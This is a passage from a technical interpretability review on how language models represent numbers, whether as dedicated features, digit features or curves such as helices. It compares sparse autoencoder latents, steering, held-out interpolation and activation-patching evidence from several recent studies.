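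In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19, mostly with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The explained variance kept rising well past each manifold's embedding dimension before it levelled off, so these autoencoders were in the diluted regime. For years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that each fired for years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade. The first kind may not be evidence for digit features, because the activations came from the last token of the prompt. Llama 3 splits a year such as 1995 into "199" and "5", so that token is the units digit itself. Numbers below 1,000 would be a better test.

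Bhalla and colleagues also propose a way to recognise the regimes from firing patterns. They reduce each latent to on or off and fit an Ising model, which gives every pair of latents a coupling that is positive if the two fire together more than the other latents would explain, and negative if they exclude each other. If nearly all couplings within a group are positive, the group captures a manifold. Nearly all negative couplings indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. For numbers, the negative case is ambiguous, because a hundred features that each represent one number would exclude each other just as the pieces of a shattered curve do.

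### Ten latents for 150 character counts

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest published example of tiling. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but works on several layers at once. They averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten latents whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

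For most counts, two of these latents are active, sometimes three, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the activations from the ten latents alone and averaged the reconstructions for each count. These averages closely followed the curve through the 150 centroids described earlier, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions, so interpolating between ten latents was enough to approximate all 150 centroids.

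This is good evidence against one feature per count. The dictionary had ample room for 150 separate latents, and learning them would have lowered the loss if Claude's activations had distinguished the counts sharply. The ranges are about as wide as you would expect given the classifier's typical error of 5 characters. For a written number, which the model doesn't have to estimate, latents could be much narrower even if the underlying geometry were the same.

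Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object. The first describes the count by which latents fire and how strongly, and the second by a position along the curve. Computation can also be described both ways. For example, one attention head compares the character count with the line width. Describing this with latents takes a large table of weights between pairs of latents. Geometrically, the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail of the latent description a "complexity tax".

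The two descriptions are equivalent only if neighbouring latents represent a value together. If the latents have perpendicular directions and fire one at a time, there is nothing to interpolate between them, so experiments are needed to determine whether a model's numbers fit both descriptions.

### Checks that separate the accounts

Four measurements on the latents give better evidence than a label does. The table lists the expected results for written numbers, excluding latents that fire for numbers in general.

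| Check | One direction per number | Digit features | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning in a small dictionary | one number per latent, common numbers only | one digit in one place | a few broad ranges covering all numbers |
| Tuning in a larger dictionary | rarer numbers appear, widths unchanged | latents for whole numbers appear | ranges narrow until noise or a landmark stops them |
| Cosine between neighbouring latents | about 0, or unordered | about 0.5 for whole numbers in the same decade | rises as ranges narrow |
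| Latents active on 42 | one | two, or one for the whole number | two or three with adjacent ranges |
| New training seed | same numbers | same digits | same subspace, ranges may shift |

**Dictionary size.** Small dictionaries are more useful for this test because, as the dictionary grows, the loss favors one latent per number however the network stores them. If the network has one feature per number, a small dictionary should have latents for common numbers such as 10 and 50 and none for rarer ones such as 87. A latent that covers the forties and fades into the thirties and fifties would be hard to explain if each number had its own feature.

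Even on a curve, however, ranges don't have to narrow as the dictionary grows. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes and suggest that the start of the line serves as an anchor. Some latents split by another variable instead. Of three that respond between about 20 and 45 characters, one fires at all line widths, one fires more on long lines and one fires more near the end of the line. Splitting also happens where no curve is involved. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, that split in a larger dictionary into latents for letters, digits and encoded text. The experimenter should therefore plot tuning against context as well as number, and count only narrowing along the number range as a sign of tiling.

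When latents are evenly spaced around the circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0 with 4 latents, 0.71 with 8 and 0.97 with 24. High cosines that follow numerical order are therefore evidence that many latents tile a curve, although separate directions for each number can also end up in order when they are crowded together. Low cosines are weak evidence either way, because the latents that capture a curve may be almost perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues tried to group nine latents for colours, days and temperatures, and could separate the three sets by firing patterns but not by decoder cosines.

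Latents that never fire have to be removed first. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, Michaud and colleagues found that some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they examined closely, none of those neighbours fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold with these latents before the extra ones stopped firing, but they cannot confirm this or any other explanation.

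**Firing together.** For each number, the experimenter counts the active latents whose tuning varies with the number and notes where their ranges lie. If the latents tile a curve, two with neighbouring ranges should be active together, one gradually weakening as the other strengthens. Digit features also give two active latents, but one of them is active again every ten numbers. Written numbers suit this check because uncertainty about a computed sum could also activate two dedicated features. A latent that covers exactly one number and fires alone doesn't settle the question, since any of the codes can produce this result.

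**Training seeds.** Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of the 131,000 latents in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared between seeds. They also found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty.

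Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, score each latent separately. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each latent in one of them, counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs, and most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a latent's encoder and decoder directions must both match those of the same partner latent, each with a cosine above 0.7.

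A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is too loose for matching latents across runs when the numbers lie on a curve. It allows an angle of just over 45 degrees, and with four or more evenly spaced latents on a circle, no direction is further than 45 degrees from the nearest latent. Every latent would have a match even if the whole set were rotated in the new run. In the two-circle code, a latent for 42 would match one for 43. The experimenter should instead compare the peaks of the tuning curves, to check whether a latent that peaks at 42 in one run has a counterpart that peaks at 42 in the others.

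If the peaks move while the subspace they span stays the same, a curve is the better explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in general, with unstable latents that rarely reappeared individually from one run to another but spanned much the same subspace. That subspace filled around 60 percent of the activation space, far more than a number curve would need, so the comparison has to use only the latents tuned to number. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to this test. Across different types of autoencoder, they found that individual directions matched poorly, but the coordinates that the latents gave to points on the same manifold matched well.

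A latent that peaks at 42 in every run is weaker evidence for a dedicated feature than it seems, because the ends of the range, or the digits, can fix which part of a manifold each latent covers. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports autoencoders that split one two-valued attribute into ten or more latents, each firing on a small set of examples with no clear meaning. Those latents were more alike across seeds and datasets than chance would predict. A latent's failure to reappear in other runs isn't conclusive either, because the dictionary may have no room for a rare number. It is fairer to compare numbers that appear about equally often.

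### The case for features as the unit of analysis

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest recent defence of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed set of "atoms", and prove that larger dictionaries should then recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. About 70 percent of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, while sets of principal components mostly shared none. Broad latents that had split in mid-sized dictionaries sometimes returned in the largest ones, so a broad feature that splits is not necessarily an artefact.

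These results make it hard to dismiss latents in general as accidents of training, but they don't settle how networks store numbers. Peng and colleagues didn't test numbers separately, and their proof that the set of atoms is unique requires atoms to occur in every combination up to a certain size. The numbers at one token position never do. Landmarks on a curve could also make its tiles persist from one dictionary size to the next, as apparently happens with Claude's character counts.

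Latents can be useful in practice even if the numbers lie on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They learned from the latents that Claude tracks the line width separately from the character count and stores the width only at the line-break token, and only then knew which curves to measure. If no one has thought to label a quantity, researchers have no values to fit a curve against, and groups of latents may be the only way to find how the model represents it. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that fire together or exclude each other, and found a previously unknown manifold in Llama for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

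## Interpolating and steering to values left out of the fit

A latent that peaks at 42 doesn't show how the activation for 42 relates to those for 41 and 43. A more direct test is to fit a curve to the activations for other numbers, use it to predict the activation for 42, and run the model with that prediction. The prediction should fail if the direction for 42 is unrelated to the others. A correct prediction is harder to interpret, because features for individual digits would also make 42 predictable from other numbers.

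### Three kinds of unseen value

A *held-out integer* is one that the experimenter leaves out of the fit, such as 42. The model still produces an activation for 42 whenever a prompt contains it, so the experimenter can compare that activation with the one the fit predicts.

A point between integers, such as 42.5, lies on the fitted curve, but the model may never produce an activation there. The experimenter can't tell from the output alone whether the point represents anything in the model, so they also have to look for natural inputs that produce an activation there.

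A *value beyond the range* lies outside the numbers used to fit the curve, such as 105 when the fit covers 10 to 99. The model has a real activation for 105, but the curve's prediction of that activation depends on how the chosen formula extends beyond the fitted data.

These tests can give different results for the same model. A curve can place 42 correctly even if the model doesn't use the part of the curve between 42 and 43.

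### Predicting a held-out integer

The experimenter fits the helix to the 63 fitting numbers in the dataset and calculates

ĥ(42) = m + C·B(42),

where m is the mean of the fitting centroids and C·B(n) is the fitted combination of a line and waves. The prediction should lie closer to the real centroid of 42 than any other number's centroid does. Otherwise the curve adds nothing to a guess based on the most similar number.

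To see what the model does with the prediction, the experimenter runs "15 + 7 =", replaces the part of the activation at "15" that lies in the helix subspace with the corresponding part of ĥ(42), and records the probability of every number token. The answer should be 49. An answer of 48 or 50 means the prediction was close to 42, while 39 or 59 means it has the right units digit but the wrong tens digit. As controls, the experimenter also patches in the real centroid of 42, which shows the best result one can expect, and the centroids of 41 and 43, which show how often a neighbour would have produced 49 anyway.

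When Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this kind of test with a random fifth of the numbers held out, the helix still outperformed a baseline built from principal components. This baseline is hard to beat because it keeps part of the real activation for the held-out number, while the helix takes only the number as input.

This result is strong evidence against unrelated directions, but a network with separate features for the tens and units digits would largely pass the same test. Six of the helix's functions, counting the constant, depend only on the units digit. They can't exactly reproduce ten perpendicular digit directions, but if perfect reconstruction scores 1, the prediction for 42 would still score about 0.6 for units digit 2 and only 0.22 for 1 and 3. The tens digit would be less distinct, because only the constant, the line and the slow circle describe it. The correct tens digit would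 score about 0.4 on average, and its neighbours would score only a little less.

In their other test, Kantamneni and Tegmark held out the numbers ending in 3 and fitted only period 100. The projected activation for 93 landed between 89 and 95. If each number had its own perpendicular direction, that activation would have no component in the helix subspace and would land at its centre. Digit features are harder to exclude, because they would put 93 near the average of the other nineties, about 94.7.

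The difference between 93 and 94.7 is too small to see in a plot. Holding out the numbers that end in 9 would be better, because digit features would put 99 near 94, an error of five. With nine or ten held-out numbers, the average error should show whether they land at their own values or in the middle of their decades.

Including the short periods separates the two hypotheses even more clearly. If the network uses the helix, the curve fitted without numbers ending in 3 still predicts 93 correctly. If the network instead stores each of the ten units digits along its own perpendicular direction, the same fit predicts a mixture in which units digits 2 and 4 each score 0.56 and 3 scores 0. The model should then treat the patched activation as 92 or 94, never as 93.

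Kantamneni and Tegmark used a shuffled helix as a control and found that it had no causal effect. Digit features would give the same result, because a random shuffle also mixes up the digits. Relabelling the digits consistently, as with the table of cosines, avoids this problem.

| Test with a fitted helix | One direction per number | Digit features | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers held out | prediction fails | units digit correct, tens digit roughly correct | correct |
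| Numbers ending in 3 held out, period 100 only | 93 lands at the centre | 93 lands near 94.7 | 93 lands near 93 |
| Numbers ending in 3 held out, short periods included | prediction fails | 93 reads as 92 or 94 | 93 reads as 93 |
| Order shuffled at random | no effect before or after | effect disappears | effect disappears |
| Digits relabelled consistently | no effect before or after | effect remains | effect disappears |

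The column for digit features applies when each digit place has ten unrelated directions. Levy and Geva's digit circles would behave like the helix in most of these tests.

### Predicting beyond the range

A fit that works between 10 and 99 is little evidence that it will work at 105. GPT-J's representation has a sharp break at 100. The helix formula also gives 5 and 105 the same position on its circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so only its linear term separates them.

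The regression doesn't determine the linear term well, because it can shift weight between that term and the wave of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted directions for the linear term and the period-100 sine were similar. Beyond 99 the two functions diverge, because the sine climbs back to its peak at 125 while the line continues at the same slope. Two fits that agree on every number up to 99 can therefore give quite different predictions for 125.

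A better experiment uses only two-digit numbers, fitting the curve to those from 10 to 79 and predicting those from 80 to 99. The prediction can't succeed if the network stores digits as perpendicular features, because the tens digits 8 and 9 never appear in the fit. A failure is less informative than a success, since it may come from the line and the slow circle, which the fit determines poorly. Repeating the fit without the line, and then without the slow circle, shows how much the prediction depends on including them.

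### Steering along a curve of ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line. In one task, the prompt gives Alice's age, says that Bob is between 1 and 10 years older, and asks for Bob's age. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 28, near the end of the network, and averaged the activations for each correct answer from 10 to 100.

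They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the 91 centroids. They fitted a similar curve through the model's average output distributions. To steer from one age to another, they moved the activation through 50 points along either the spline or the straight line between the two centroids, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

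Along the spline, the probability moved steadily through adjacent ages, while along the straight line it jumped between ages that were far apart. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. Summed over the 50 points, this distance was 5.21 for the spline and 13.49 for the straight line. Distances between ages along the activation spline had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the output curve, whereas straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.36.

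These results do little to distinguish a number manifold from dedicated features, which would produce much the same pattern. The spline passes through every centroid, so steering from 36 to 91 takes the activation through the centroids for 37, 38, 39 and so on. The model would output these ages in order even if each had its own perpendicular direction. In that case, points on a straight line from 36 to 91 would combine only the directions for those two ages, so the output would jump from 36 to 91.

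The same applies to the correlations, which Wurgaft and colleagues calculated for ages from the centroids alone. In the perpendicular code, all centroids are equally far apart in a straight line. The path along a spline from 36 to 91 has 55 steps of about the same length, and so does the path along the curve of outputs if the model answers with confidence. Both lengths grow in proportion to the difference in age, which gives a correlation close to 1. Even a random order of the ages would probably give a high correlation along the two splines, because a path with more steps is longer whatever the order. The value of 0.36 is therefore more informative, since it indicates that ages closer in value tend to have somewhat closer activations.

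Steering along the spline changes only the 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaces the whole activation, including parts unrelated to age. This difference may cause some of the unnatural outputs, so a straight line within the same 64 components would be a fairer comparison.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the reverse direction by choosing a sequence of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For ages, the resulting path matched the spline with R² = 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. For weekdays, months and letters, R² was between 0.75 and 0.78. This shows that the model needs activations near the spline to produce the ages in order, but if each age had its own feature, the path would also have to pass near each age's direction.

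Leaving some ages out of the fit would test whether the spline can predict them. If the spline is fitted without 42 and the model still outputs 42 when steered to a point between 41 and 43, perpendicular features can't explain the result. A spline may fail this test even when the numbers lie on a helix, because it assumes that neighbouring numbers have similar activations. For example, suppose a cubic through 40, 41, 43 and 44 is used to predict the value at 42 of each wave in the helix, where the true value is 1. It predicts 0.98 for a wave with period 10 and 0.68 for period 5, but −1.67 for period 2, because that wave changes sign between even and odd numbers. If the spline fails, the experimenter should try fitting a helix before concluding that the numbers don't lie on a curve.

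### Interpolating probes

One can also interpolate the direction that reads a value rather than the activation that stores it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number roughly follow that distribution. The researchers used nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100, and trained a linear classifier to identify the mean from the activation. Its accuracy rose from 87 percent in the first layer to 99 percent in the last.

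The classifier has one probe direction for each mean. Sarfati and colleagues combined the directions for 300 and 400 and report that the result resembles the trained direction for 350. They conclude that the probes form a continuous family. Their baseline is the cosine between random directions, which is about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Exceeding this baseline is weak evidence for a continuous family, since the trained direction for 300 might also resemble the one for 350. The combined direction should be closer to the trained direction for 350 than either neighbour is.

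The kernel method used for this comparison also reduces to averaging the two directions, because as defined it multiplies rows of the probes' similarity table by the inverse of that table. An averaged probe gives the average of its neighbours' scores, so it can never score higher than both. It has to be rescaled, for example to the length of a trained probe, before it can be used as a classifier alongside the trained probes. For numbers, a good test would be to train probes without 42, interpolate one for 42, rescale it, and count how often it gives the highest score on real activations for 42.

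Successfully interpolating or steering to a mean left out of the fit is weak evidence about how the model stores individual numbers. Suppose the model had a separate direction for every integer and activated each in proportion to the integer's predicted probability. With a standard deviation of 100, the predictions for means of 300 and 350 overlap so much that their activations would have a cosine similarity of 0.94. The average of the activations for 300 and 400 would have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the activation for 350. The activations for different means would therefore lie on a smooth curve even though every integer had its own direction.

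Sarfati and colleagues also steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Along a straight line, the predictions became much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Along a spline through the centroids, the spread stayed close to 100. The logits of a normal distribution form a parabola, and averaging the parabolas for 300 and 700 gives exactly the parabola for 500, with the same spread. The straight line must therefore widen the predictions because the model's activations or logits depart from this ideal. Steering with interpolated probe directions kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500.

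### Are there states between weekdays?

None of these experiments shows that a point between two neighbouring centroids has a meaning of its own. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined this for the days of the week in *Spokes, Not a Ring*. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they built the ring as a closed spline through seven centroids, but they conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

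Their first experiment moved the activation around the ring at constant speed in layer 2, at the weekday token of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The model's later activations and outputs changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Steering in layer 28 gave a much smoother change. The same difference between layers appeared on the arithmetic prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so the smooth transitions in that earlier study may partly reflect its choice of a late layer.

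Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity, meaning how much a very small change in layer 2 alters the activation near the end of the network. The table shows the sensitivity between weekdays divided by the sensitivity at weekdays.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
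| Random, perpendicular to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

If the model switches from one day to the next, its sensitivity along the ring has to rise somewhere, so a high value is only weak evidence for separate states. Sensitivity along random directions is better evidence that points between weekdays are unusual for the model, but the difference is small in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL.

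The more convincing experiments test inputs that might fill the gaps between weekdays on the ring. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the ring might also represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays are about 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount.

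They also tested whether the shifts affect the model's predictions. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the weekday up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the "late minus early" direction outside the ring made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. In this model, at least, the predicted time depends on a direction separate from position around the ring.

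Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation towards the centre of the ring rather than into the gaps between days. When both days were equally likely, the activation was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. Activations still lined up with one day or the other, although the two groups were hard to separate for adjacent days. Wurgaft and colleagues reported a compatible result in Llama 3.1 70B, where harder weekday sums produced a series of separate rings with less certain outputs.

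Gupta and colleagues examined 32,799 short passages of web text that end in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered. The researchers then replaced the weekday in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius and left seven clear clusters, because context had mostly moved all seven days together. Some clustering is unavoidable because they read the activation at the weekday token, where the input already determines the day. A more informative test would use a day that the model has to infer.

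Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The higher sensitivity between weekdays may depend on how they drew the curve, since another curve through the same centroids would pass through different points between them. The logits of the weekday names contribute substantially to the effect, though some of it remained after they removed these tokens from the output. It's unclear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that the model produces naturally. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and the study didn't test a continuous one such as colour.

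Position in space is a continuous quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small video model to predict the movement of a car in a valley, where natural frames cover the whole range of positions. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced a blurred car in the middle of the path. Intermediate points are meaningful in this case because the model regularly processes frames showing those positions.

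### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau is a region where small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers. The output changes quickly at the region's edge. Gupta and colleagues draw on earlier studies that found plateaus around natural activations, and treat the seven zones of low sensitivity as a sign of seven states. But plateaus can also appear when the code is continuous, because a model that answers reliably has to output one value rather than its neighbour.

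The two-circle code shows how this happens. Suppose a model multiplies the scores for 42 and 43 by a constant to get logits, and the constant is large enough that the model favours 42 over 43 by 10,000 to 1 when the activation is exactly at 42. Then suppose the activation moves along the curve towards 43.

| Position | Odds of 42 over 43 |
|---|---|
| 42 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 42.25 | about 100 to 1 |
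| 42.4 | about 6 to 1 |
| 42.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 42.75 | about 1 to 100 |

The position changes steadily, but the output stays at 42 for almost half the distance and then switches to 43. A more confident model would switch even more sharply. The perpendicular code gives nearly the same odds on a straight path from 42 to 43, because the difference between the scores for 42 and 43 also falls steadily, so the shape of the transition between neighbouring integers can't distinguish the two accounts. Steering from 41 to 43 is more useful, because only an ordered code makes 42 the most likely output in the middle.

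Each layer between the intervention and the output can sharpen the steps further. In Llama, Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between weekdays and the gaps grew with depth. Steering the same code may therefore produce a smooth change near the output but steps in an early layer. Measuring the response at several layers shows where the steps form. If they are weak just after the intervention and grow gradually, later computation is probably creating them.

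Plateaus affect tests on held-out integers too. A predicted activation for 42 that is off by a quarter of a step may still produce the correct answer. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the curve is accurate, so the experimenter should also report the distance to the real centroid. In steering experiments, a push too small to leave the plateau around 42 may appear to have no effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the direction. Increasing the push gradually until the answer changes avoids this mistake.

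### Testing the gaps between numbers

The weekday results make it quite plausible that Llama has no meaningful states between the written numbers 42 and 43. That wouldn't imply that each number has its own feature. The seven weekdays are arranged in order in a shared low-dimensional space, and a hundred separate states could lie on a helix in the same way. The position of 42 would still be predictable from the other numbers, even if the fitted curve passed through no meaningful states between 42 and 43.

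Decimals offer a test similar to the one with clock times. In a sentence such as "The pipe is 42.", where a decimal digit is likely to follow, the experimenter steers the activation at "42" part of the way towards 43. If the points between the two represent fractions, the model should predict higher decimals as the activation approaches 43. The steering has to stay small enough that the model still treats the whole number as 42. Steering by the same distance in a random direction serves as a control.

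Natural inputs can also show whether the model uses the gap between neighboring integers. The modifier has to come before the number, as in "just over 42" or "just under 43", because in "42.5" the model processes "42" before it reaches the decimal. These phrases should move the two activations towards each other along the curve, and further than neutral phrases such as "exactly 42" do. To compare contexts, the experimenter can put every number into the same sentence and subtract the average activation, as with the web passages.

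Quantities that the model has to estimate, such as Claude's character count with its broad, overlapping features, are more likely to fill the gaps between numbers. An uncertain sum such as "about 40 plus 7" may also do this at the last token, or it may behave like the uncertain weekdays and weaken the activation without moving it between numbers. The experimenter has to examine single activations to distinguish these cases, because centroids can hide separate groups.

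## Patching a numeric value from one prompt into another

In the steering experiments, the experimenter usually constructed the activation. Activation patching instead copies an activation that the model produced for another prompt, so its accuracy is not in doubt. But copying a whole activation shows little about how it represents the number. The experiment becomes informative when the experimenter copies only part of the activation and knows in advance which part would carry the number under each account.

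### Copying all or part of an activation

The two prompts should differ only in the number. The *clean* prompt "42 + 7 =" supplies the activation h_clean at the token "42", and the *corrupted* prompt "15 + 7 =" receives it. In the same layer of the corrupted run, the experimenter replaces the activation h_corr at "15" with

h′ = h_corr + PPᵀ(h_clean − h_corr),

and lets the model compute the remaining layers. The columns of P are k perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by PPᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions, so the patch changes k coordinates and leaves the others as they were for 15. If k equals the full dimension of the activation, h′ is simply h_clean, and the patch is a full patch.

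The token position determines what the patch moves. A patch at the first operand moves that operand, so the answer should change from 22 to 49. A patch at the last token of the prompt, in a late layer, moves the answer. Using "42 + 3 =" as the clean prompt distinguishes the two. Patching the operand still gives 49, because the activation at 42 doesn't depend on the 3 that comes after it, but patching the answer gives 45.

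### Scoring a patch

A logit difference compares the answer that the clean number calls for with the original answer:

z = logit(49) − logit(22).

Dividing the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs makes different prompts comparable:

recovery = (z_patched − z_corrupted) / (z_clean − z_corrupted).

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means the model answered as it does for the clean prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only the change in the clean answer's logit. That measure would also increase if a patch raised the logits of all numbers equally, whereas the logit difference would not change.

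Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the fraction of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives 49 as its top answer. It is easier to interpret than recovery but hides partial effects. If z is −8 in the corrupted run and 8 in the clean run, a patch that raises z to −1 has a recovery of 0.44 and an IIA of 0. A patch that raises z to 1 has a recovery of 0.56 and an IIA of 1. Reporting both measures avoids this problem.

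The usual control is a patch along k random directions. If the effect is roughly linear, a random subspace produces on average k/d of the full patch's effect, where d is the dimension of the space it is drawn from. For 6 directions out of 4,096, that is 0.15 percent, which almost any sensible subspace would beat. Drawing the 6 directions from the 62 dimensions that the 63 fitting centroids span raises the baseline to about 10 percent. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) uses a control of this stricter kind, with random subspaces drawn from the leading principal components of the activations at the patched site.

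### Why a full patch cannot separate the accounts

As the artificial codes showed, a full patch works however the network stores the number. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for two prompts of the same length, replacing the activations at every position of one layer changes the output exactly as much as replacing the input, because later layers compute the output from those activations alone. A patch at one position can have a smaller effect if other positions also carry information about the number.

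A patch restricted to a few dimensions can distinguish the codes if the same dimensions are used for every number. In the artificial codes, we can measure a patch's effect by how far it moves the clean number's score relative to the corrupted number's score. Averaged over all pairs of numbers, the restricted patch's effect as a share of the full patch's effect equals the share of variance that its dimensions capture. With the best four dimensions, this share is 100 percent for the two-circle code, 22 percent for the digit code, roughly a third for the random directions in 20 dimensions and 4 percent for the perpendicular code.

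The test must require one subspace to work for all numbers. For a single pair such as 42 and 15, patching along the difference between their activations is equivalent to replacing the whole activation, however the network encodes numbers. An experimenter who fits a direction to a few pairs can therefore get a perfect score without finding anything that other numbers share.

### Swapping the character count

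The line-count study by Gurnee and colleagues contains a patch restricted to six dimensions. Their prompt breaks lines at 50 characters, and its last line ends after 42 characters with the word "called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and the full stop, so Claude 3.5 Haiku should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count c:

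h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

The rest of the activation, including its information about the text's topic, stays the same. They made this change in three adjacent early layers, probably because changing only one would leave the old count in the others. They also set the count on the token before "called" to c − 6, so that the counts at the two positions were consistent.

The experiment used the whole average vectors, and then only the part of them inside the six leading principal components. Changing those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Patching the number of characters remaining, whose representation lies on a curve with 92 percent of its variance in two dimensions, also changed the prediction.

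The swap shows that the model uses the curve's subspace, which the spectrum alone could not show. It is weaker evidence about how finely that subspace separates nearby counts, because the only relevant outputs are the word and a line break, and "aluminum" should fit at a count of either 25 or 35. A stricter test would find the count at which the line break becomes more likely than the word, which should be just above 40, and repeat this with words of different lengths.

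### Patching in a helix

An addition prompt has a different answer for every number, so it better tests whether a few dimensions keep all the numbers distinct. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation at the operand with its reconstruction from the fitted helix. The table compares the average rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer for this helix patch, a full patch, nine principal components, the helix without its linear component, and a degree-nine polynomial.

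| Task | Full patch | Helix | Principal components | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, even a only | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

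For addition, the helix produces 86 percent of the full patch's effect. If each number had its own perpendicular direction and later layers read the number along it, the helix's eight functions would produce only about 8 percent. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but does much worse. A polynomial of degree nine can turn at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 turns about twenty times between 0 and 99. The difference therefore shows that addition depends on the short periods, but it doesn't show that these periods form smooth circles, because digit features also repeat every ten numbers.

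The helix does worse than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On division, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix, so the short periods seem to add little when the answer depends mostly on the rough size of the number. The comparison is less fair for multiplication because that task uses only even numbers. The period-2 wave has the same value for all of them, so the helix has only seven useful functions against nine principal components.

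Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat a, so it may be the most direct test of whether a reconstruction preserves the number. On this task, the helix produces 68 percent of the full effect and the first nine principal components produce 71 percent. The other 29 percent comes from outside those nine dimensions. Part of it could come from separate directions for individual numbers, or from further waves that the helix leaves out.

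At the last token, where GPT-J holds the answer, patching in a nine-parameter helix fit to a + b worked better in some layers than patching in 27 principal components. This is further evidence that the model uses a periodic code for sums as well as operands.

### One direction for comparing two numbers

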